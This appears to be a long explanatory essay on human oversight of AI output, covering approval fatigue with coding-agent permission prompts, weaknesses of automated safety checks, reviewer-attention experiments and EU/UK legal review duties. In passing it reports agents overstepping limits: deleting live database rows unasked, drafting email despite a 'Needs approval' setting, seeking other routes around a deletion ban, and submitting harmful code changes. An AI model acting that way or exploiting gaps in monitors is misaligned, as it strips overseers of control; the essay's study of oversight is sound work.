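The user also has other work to do. If they spend 10 minutes of each hour reviewing 50 requests, they have an average of 12 seconds for each. At 240 words a minute, they can read 48 words in that time, which is enough for most single commands but not for a hundred-line script. If opening and understanding a script takes two minutes, they can check only 5 of the 50 requests, with no time left for the other 45. A second agent making as many requests would halve the time available for each.

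### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate as 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or that the company calculated the rate differently.

Users refuse 3% of requests, but this figure, like any override rate, doesn't show how careful they are. People also refuse harmless commands, perhaps because they have changed their minds or prefer another method. If 10 of every 1,000 proposed commands are dangerous, the 30 that users refuse could include all 10 or none of them.

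| Per 1,000 requests | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless commands refused | 20 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |

To tell these users apart, a company would need to know which commands they refused, how long they looked at long requests compared with short ones, and how many approved commands later caused damage. Deliberately planting errors in the requests would let the company directly measure the share that users catch.

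There is some evidence for both explanations. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, and people may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way. Meanwhile, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests, either altogether or for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. Those users may trust the agent, or they may be tired of answering requests.

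### One dangerous command among the requests

Anthropic then ran the seeded test. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different.)

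| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, but the result fits the older findings on monitoring.

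The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed. Adding their review to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Real users may do better than 13.6%, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch than the subtle mistakes an agent makes. The published results don't include how often testers refused harmless commands, so the study gives no false correction rate.

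Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

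### How experienced users supervise

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

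Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen and may have supervised this way from the start. Also, not every interruption is a correction. Users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing information or fix a mistake, and another 17% because the agent was slow or doing too much.

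In Ghanem's terms, these users have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop." Interrupting the agent works well if the user can still undo the damage, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file. Irreversible actions seem to be rare, making up about 0.8% of Anthropic's sample of actions from other companies' software, but at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still take about eight of them.

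Some of the decline in supervision may be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Who reads the code

Approving a command that edits a file is different from reviewing the resulting code. Developers often review the code later, when they read a complete set of changes before adding it to the project. Anthropic's automated check allows the agent's edits to files inside the project without examining them, because developers can review and reverse them through version control, which records each change.

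*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, provides the closest 2026 measurement of that review. In Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts and interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. They objected at about the same rate when they left all the coding to the agent. These users were clearly paying attention to the results, but the figures don't show how closely they read the code or how many errors they missed. Someone can object because the program crashed, without having read any of the code.

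The amount of code to review is also growing. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more sets of changes. If their reviewers have no extra time, each set gets about a fifth less review time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 case in which review worked, with the human maintainer of an open-source project refusing a harmful change from an AI agent. However, the institute warns that several such cases only narrowly avoided harm and depended on human vigilance to do so.

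### An Amazon engineer's case against repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that human-in-the-loop review "isn't necessarily the gold standard" and that people are not very consistent (*Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes his comparison with a hospital emergency room, where new staff run to every alarm but stop responding after enough false ones, and then one day an alarm is real. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

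The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports him on this. It also suggests that people start from a low level, so shorter shifts would not solve the problem.

His alternative is "accountability end to end". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record the named person it acted for. If the agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, that person is responsible, whether or not they approved the script. This gives people a reason to think about what they let an agent do. It doesn't stop the outage, so Amazon also bans some destructive actions, caps each agent's access and narrows that access further for each task.

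Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running large numbers of agents, which are worth less to customers if a person has to approve every step. Brandwine gives no catch rates for either approach, and Amazon's interest is a reason to want evidence beyond his word.

### Fewer requests, tighter limits and automated checks

A company can limit approval requests to actions that could do real damage. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a filter removes 900 harmless ones, the user sees 100 requests, 10 of them dangerous. The user can then spend ten times as long on each request in the same total time, and people are less likely to miss a target when targets are more common. But the user never sees a dangerous action that the filter wrongly treats as harmless.

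Past approvals are a risky basis for deciding when an agent should ask for approval. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adapts to its user. In a test with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, the agent began asking less often and stopped seeking approval for low-risk plans, though it still had to ask about changes to security-sensitive files. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of requests. A user who approved everything out of boredom would therefore get fewer requests, just like one who had checked each action and found it sound.

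Limits on an agent's actions work even when nobody is paying attention. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, can restrict Claude Code to writing in the folder where it started. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the internet break the isolation. This restriction also doesn't protect files inside the folder, so it might not have saved the source code that "tool" overwrote. Brandwine adds that an agent without permission to delete a database may look for another way to get the same result. He says explaining the reason for the ban works much better, but gives no figures.

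Automated checks are quick and don't tire. Anthropic's check, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. A fast filter examines each risky type of action, and a slower model rechecks whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52 real cases.

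In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

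A check can also start with a trial run of the command. The system in *Shall We Approve?* runs it in a sandbox and gives a language model a short report of what changed. This caught both the overwritten source code and the deleted tables, which auto mode had let through. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, and the average cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. A person could use the same reports, but a typical one is about 900 characters, or roughly 150 words, and would take nearly 40 seconds to read. That is about three times as long as the user with 50 requests an hour has for each one. A trial run also can't show what happens after an email reaches a customer.

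Automated checks can leave users unsure who is reviewing an agent's actions. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for an email tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking them. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the action as not needing approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to approve every draft. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automated reviewer, but it is off by default.

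## Experiments on what makes reviewers check more carefully

In a large experiment, offering reviewers a bonus for accuracy made no difference. In several others, having the AI explain its answers led people to accept more of them, whether right or wrong. Showing people arguments for and against an answer seems to help them reject wrong ones, but it can also make them less likely to accept right ones. How well such measures work depends largely on why reviewers miss errors, because someone who lacks the knowledge to see a mistake won't find it by trying harder.

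### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 paid online workers check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared all the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. They also varied three features of the task at random:

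| Change to the task | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers who rejected a figure had to type the correct one | They accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones |
| The AI's first three figures were all wrong instead of all right | Little or no effect on the next seven |
| The most accurate 10% of workers earned a bonus | Little or no effect |

The typing rule in *Bias in the Loop* lowered both the catch rate and the false correction rate. The abstract presents the rule as harmful because workers let more errors through, but overall accuracy was slightly higher with the rule (68%) than without it (66%), a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment. Most real systems are wrong much less often than four times in seven, so the drop in false corrections would matter more there. For example, if the rule lowered the catch rate by 3 percentage points and the false correction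 rate by 8, workers checking 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong, would miss one or two more errors but wrongly change 76 fewer correct figures.

A firm that can't accept the extra misses could do what Beck and colleagues suggest and have one group decide whether each figure is right and another correct the ones the first group rejects. Reviewers would then have no reason to approve a doubtful figure just to avoid typing a correction.

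The second, more surprising result is that workers did not become noticeably more suspicious after three wrong answers in a row, or less suspicious after three right ones. But complacency usually follows a long run of reliable answers, so a ten-table task may be too short to produce it. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the catch rate was lowest among people who had already answered at least 50 requests.

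### Effort or skill

Workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others:

| Error in the AI's figure | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Misspelt, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Correct figure for the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure that did not meet the definition in the instructions | 31% |

Beck and colleagues think the workers were already trying hard, so ability limited their accuracy. They point out that the bonus didn't help, people often spent longer on a table than expected, and some wrote in to say the work was motivating. Accuracy also varied a lot between tables, whereas people who clicked without looking would have given much the same answers for every table.

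That is probably right about the conceptual errors. Workers missed 18% of the misspelt figures, which is a rough measure of inattention, since almost anyone who compares two numbers can see that they differ. They missed 69% of the conceptual errors, and lack of knowledge is the most likely reason for most of the difference. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. More effort could have lowered that share, since workers who looked harder might have found more reasons to doubt the figure.

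The evidence is weaker for the other errors. The bonus was £0.75 for the top tenth of workers, so the average worker could expect about 7.5 pence, or less than 4% of the £1.95 they earned for the task. A larger bonus might have worked. The typing rule added only a few seconds of work but still changed people's answers, so effort mattered to them. After statistical adjustment, workers who spent longer caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

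### Sceptics, enthusiasts and harsh grades

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for these and for time spent.

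Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as knowing more about company reports. Their advantage would also shrink or reverse with a system that is seldom wrong, because their extra false corrections would count for more. Still, a firm that lets the people keenest on a new AI tool volunteer to review its output may be choosing the wrong reviewers. Beck and colleagues have the same worry about AI researchers who evaluate automated systems.

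A grading experiment also suggests that confidence with technology is no protection. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, surveyed 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, and for others it was 2, so the suggestion was always three points off. The researchers said that it came from either a colleague or an AI grader. This is how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade, on average:

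| Fair grade | Suggested grade | Suggestion from a colleague | Suggestion from an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When teachers thought an unfairly harsh grade came from an AI, they left more of the harshness uncorrected. After adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. The supposed source made no significant difference for the overly generous grade. On average, teachers made the suggested grades fairer, but every suggestion was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether they also make correct grades worse.

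Lack of skill can't explain the remaining errors, since teachers only had to count the correct answers. But some may have been deliberate. Teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account, so one who gave a struggling pupil a 4 instead of a 2 may have been acting out of kindness. Kindness doesn't explain why teachers were less likely to correct harsh grades labelled as coming from an AI.

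The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a belief that a harsh AI grader is competent. But they also found that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

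Employers could also warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people who received such a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. Noticing that a system makes errors is easier than correcting a particular one, so these figures are not catch rates. The trial of warnings for doctors did measure performance, and the warnings raised scores.

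### Why a better AI needs a bigger bonus

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the harder and costlier it is to motivate people to check it. One reason is that a firm that pays only for errors caught must offer more per error as errors become rarer. If a proper check takes 50 pence worth of a reviewer's time and always finds any error, the firm must offer at least £5 per error if the AI is wrong one time in 10, £50 if one time in 100, and £500 if one time in 1,000. Eventually the reward exceeds the harm a typical error would do.

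A different problem with a bonus for overall accuracy, like the one for the emissions workers, is that it can reward reviewers who approve everything unread. If the AI is right 99% of the time, these reviewers are also 99% accurate, and may well score higher than a careful colleague who wrongly changes a few good outputs.

Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so people and AI together can do worse with a very good system than with a mediocre one. He tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed 44 résumés with AI systems of different quality. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to a description quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). The data came from an international test of adult skills.

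According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, blindly followed its recommendations and did not improve with practice. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

Blind agreement alone doesn't fully explain this result, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better system would have been as accurate as that system. Either the recruiters with the weaker system were more accurate than the better system itself, which would be a strong argument for keeping people alert, or those with the better system also overruled it when it was right, which would be an argument for letting it decide alone.

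Firms can keep reviewers attentive by adding deliberate errors that never reach a customer. The effect is similar to that of using a worse AI, which few firms would buy for this purpose.

### False guns in real bags

Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners fake images of guns and bombs. This gives regular practice to screeners who might go years without seeing a real one.

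The same method could work at the letting agency. The software would occasionally change a notice period in a draft that the agency had already verified. If the assistant spotted the error, he would see a message explaining that it was a test. If he clicked send, the software would hold the email so that the test didn't misinform a tenant, restore the correct period and show him what he had missed.

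The best evidence that seeding works still comes from laboratory searches by Becker and colleagues, where it helped if the seeds looked like the real targets. The benefit is harder to demonstrate at an airport, because supervisors can count the false guns a screener misses but not the real ones.

The need for similarity is a serious limit. A firm that plants mistyped figures may get reviewers who are excellent at finding those but no better at finding the conceptual errors that the emissions workers usually missed. It would do better to plant mistakes that its own AI made and someone later discovered. Even then, a reviewer who doesn't understand the subject needs an explanation of each missed error as well as a score.

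Seeding may also increase false corrections. If Wolfe is right that people demand more evidence when errors are rare, making errors more common should lead reviewers to reject more drafts, both good and bad. Suppose the agency's model errs in 10 of 1,000 drafts, and the manager adds 40 drafts with seeded errors. Suppose also that this raises the catch rate from 25% to 40% and the false correction rate from 1% to 2%. The assistant then catches 1.5 more real errors on average and spoils about 10 more good drafts. The seeding is worthwhile only if a missed error does nearly seven times as much harm as a spoiled draft, which is probably true of a wrong notice period.

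Seeded errors also make a bonus more practical. With 50 errors to find in 1,040 drafts instead of 10 in 1,000, the break-even reward falls from £50 to about £10. The firm doesn't save money, because it also pays rewards for the seeded errors, but the assistant earns a reward five times as often. The firm also learns which seeded errors he missed.

### Explanations that persuade

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI's explanation helps a reviewer by exposing faulty reasoning. The field experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs funding contests for social ventures. In it, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community screened 48 entries in a contest on health equity. They worked with no AI, with a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail each entry, or with a recommendation and a written reason for it.

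Screeners using AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. The AI's written reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria. On matters of judgement, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a reason, and experts were as susceptible as the others.

Following the AI more often would be fine if it led to better decisions. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that AI recommendations, with or without reasons, led to better decisions than screening without AI, but that the reasons added nothing to quality. In the newest version, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, plain recommendations improved decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not.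 Screeners who were given reasons were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, and they rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept.

The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't establish which ventures would succeed. Still, wrongly rejecting an entry at this stage is worse than wrongly passing one, because only entries that pass are reviewed again.

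Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. Screeners who looked further into the AI's factual grounds for failing an entry overruled the AI more often, especially when it had given a reason. This may show that closer reading exposes errors, but screeners who already disagreed with the AI would also have looked for evidence.

Other studies have had similar results. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) found the same when people read a model's reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations, however persuasive, did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with the AI's prediction alone. The most persuasive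 ones also seemed to slow people down and make it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The fraud analysts who saw explanations of risk scores also took longer and were not significantly more accurate.

There is at least one clear exception. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam:

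| | AI's answer only | AI's answer and its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Right overall | 48.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was wrong on 40% of the questions. People who saw only its answers would have been more accurate, at 60%, if they had accepted them all. Those who also saw explanations were more accurate than the AI but still missed more than half of its errors.

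An explanation should help most when checking it is easier than solving the problem from scratch. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A screener can't do this with a claim that a venture lacks originality. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports research consistent with this, in which changing the effort and rewards of engaging with explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers.

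Links to sources make checking quicker by telling the reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to want to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the linked evidence while doing a task.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has formed an opinion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as one effort to make people evaluate an AI's input before they reach a final decision. Forming an opinion first is meant to make reviewers notice any disagreement with the AI before they adopt its answer.

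Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 95% accuracy, the reviewer alone manages 80%, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's first answer right | 760 | 40 |
| Reviewer's first answer wrong | 190 | 10 |

The reviewer will disagree with 40 of the AI's 50 errors, but also with 190 of its correct answers. If she always keeps her own answer, 200 errors will remain, compared with 50 if she always accepts the AI's. To improve on the AI, she has to resolve more than 83% of the 230 disagreements correctly.

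This helps explain why the results have been mixed. Judging first lets reviewers notice disagreements but doesn't help them work out who is right. It did not help physicians overall in the heart-sound trial. It should work better where the reviewer can settle a disagreement another way, such as by opening the lease or phoning the customer. It also takes longer, because the reviewer does the whole job before getting any help.

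Showing reviewers arguments on both sides takes less of their time. In *Evaluating the False Trust*, this was the only kind of explanation that made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also raised the catch rate in the experiment on reporting illegal posts.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reported a less encouraging result. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers had 192 people answer questions too difficult for most non-specialists, with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. Half read its arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it, and the rest went straight to the chat.

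The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. If the model is right three times as often as it is wrong, a loss of 3 percentage points on the questions it gets right cancels a gain of 9 points on the others. With a more accurate model, an even smaller loss would cancel the same gain.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from the model and let them research the claims online. Half also received the model's advice on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong. Telling reviewers to look things up may therefore fail if they mainly look for confirmation. A firm could instead ask them to search for one specific fact that would prove the answer wrong.

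### When people make good work worse

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study in which people who chatted with a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, those who continued the chat past the first exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have succeeded partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's, a simple strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

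Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which also found that the results depended on relative ability. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, shows how large that loss might be. In this trial at Yale, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, they also graded the models' answers without any human involvement:

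| | Model's answer alone | Participants' work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | about 5 to 6 | about 4.3 |

People improved on the weaker models' answers, but with the strongest models they handed in much worse work than those models produced alone. The quality of their work did not rise with the model's training compute, but better models reduced the time they took by about 8% for each year of progress.

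Money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 if their work scored at least 5, a far stronger incentive than the emissions workers had. The best models' answers averaged more than 6, so submitting one unchanged would usually have earned the bonus.

Merali concludes that people actively made the strongest models' work worse by pulling it towards their own level. That is possible, but people in the trial worked with a chatbot and decided what to ask it and how much of its text to use, rather than being given a finished answer to approve. Some may have asked for help with only part of the task, or written the report themselves and used the model to polish it. They would then never have had a better answer to spoil. A trial that gave reviewers the model's complete answer and graded it before and after their edits would show whether the edits made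 it worse.

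## Legal duties to review and what they have changed

Lawmakers who worry that a computer will make a harmful decision about someone often require a person to take part in the decision. The main rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom set conditions for that person's role, but none requires an organisation to show what share of the computer's errors its reviewers catch.

There is little evidence so far that these duties make people check more carefully. The EU's most detailed rule doesn't apply yet. The UK's data protection regulator found hiring managers who rejected low-scoring candidates after barely a glance. Lawyers can be punished personally for what they sign, yet they still file court papers that cite cases an AI invented.

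### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text of the Act's main rule on oversight, which applies mostly to the provider, the company that makes the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop.

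The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest demand. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on judging AI output critically but still did much worse when the advice was wrong. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias, system design and the setting in which people use the system. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of requiring awareness of it. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't control how many cases its customer's staff must decide in an hour.

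The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the customer, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, although a court could decide that "support" includes it. The privacy association IAPP reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The letting agency could put the assistant's name on such a chart, but the chart would not show whether he ever opened a lease.

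Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those areas can do great harm.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them a few days before then (summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. So the AI Act can't yet have changed how anyone reviews, except at firms that prepared early.

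When the duties apply, they could make reviewers easier to assess. Another article requires providers to declare how accurate their systems are, and deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. A deployer that also recorded every override could compare its override rate with the declared error rate to work out the highest catch rate its reviewers could have. The oversight articles don't require this.

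### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

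Article 22 restricts only decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. The restriction no longer applies if an employee takes a real part in the decision, but the article doesn't define how large that part must be. While the UK was still bound by the EU rule, its regulator warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't show they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

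The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held about her, SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

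The court ruled that the score was itself an automated decision because lenders "draw strongly" on it. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Had the court ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the refusal to OQ, because SCHUFA could have said that the bank decided, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling rests on the referring German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A company therefore can't rely on the mere presence of a loan officer later in the process.

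Much like the override rate, this test measures how much influence the score has but can't show whether anyone checked the score well. Measuring influence was enough for OQ's case, which was about her right to an explanation.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to a breach of Article 22. A fine for having no person involved gives other companies a strong reason to add one, but a weaker reason to check whether that person catches anything. The EU was still negotiating changes to the GDPR when White & Case described them in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

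### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own version. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and a minister can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. The new test came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

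The Act also made it easier to use automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Unless sensitive data such as health records are involved, a company can now generally let software decide, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and ask for human intervention.

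The regulator, the ICO, explains what it means by "meaningful" in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the outcome before it affects anyone. Every decision needs this review, so spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance as forthcoming.

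| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | What evidence it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | System logs, but no catch rate | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Undefined, but enough that the decision is not "solely" automated | No catch rate | May 2018 |
| UK test | Meaningful involvement in each decision | A record of the person's role, according to draft guidance | February 2026 |

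The GDPR's wording comes closest to requiring only that a person be present, though regulators and courts have interpreted it more strictly. The AI Act and the UK test require a capable person with real power. Under any of these rules, a reviewer could meet every written condition and still miss most errors.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers that use software to score job applicants. Most believed the software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager trained to review all the scores concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

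It is easy to understand why the manager reviews only the green candidates. Suppose 500 people apply, and the software marks 50 green and 350 red. At three minutes each, reviewing the green candidates takes two and a half hours, and reviewing the red ones would take another 17 and a half. But if the software is wrong about 5% of the red candidates, 17 or 18 suitable people lose their chance because nobody looks at their applications. Women with a low AI risk score in the Swedish screening trial were at a similar disadvantage, although a radiologist still read their scans.

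The ICO's inquiry began before the new test was law, so it can't show whether the test has changed anything. Employers can now either review every candidate meaningfully or openly automate the decisions and provide the legal safeguards. A rejected applicant could be better off with an openly automated decision than with one a manager only glanced at, because the applicant would have a right to be told about the decision and to contest it.

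### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on how the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx. The system compared the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis, and marked the claim for denial if the two weren't on Cigna's list of acceptable pairs. A company doctor then signed off the denials in batches, generally without opening the patients' files.

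Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is the full-time work of around 70 doctors for the two months.

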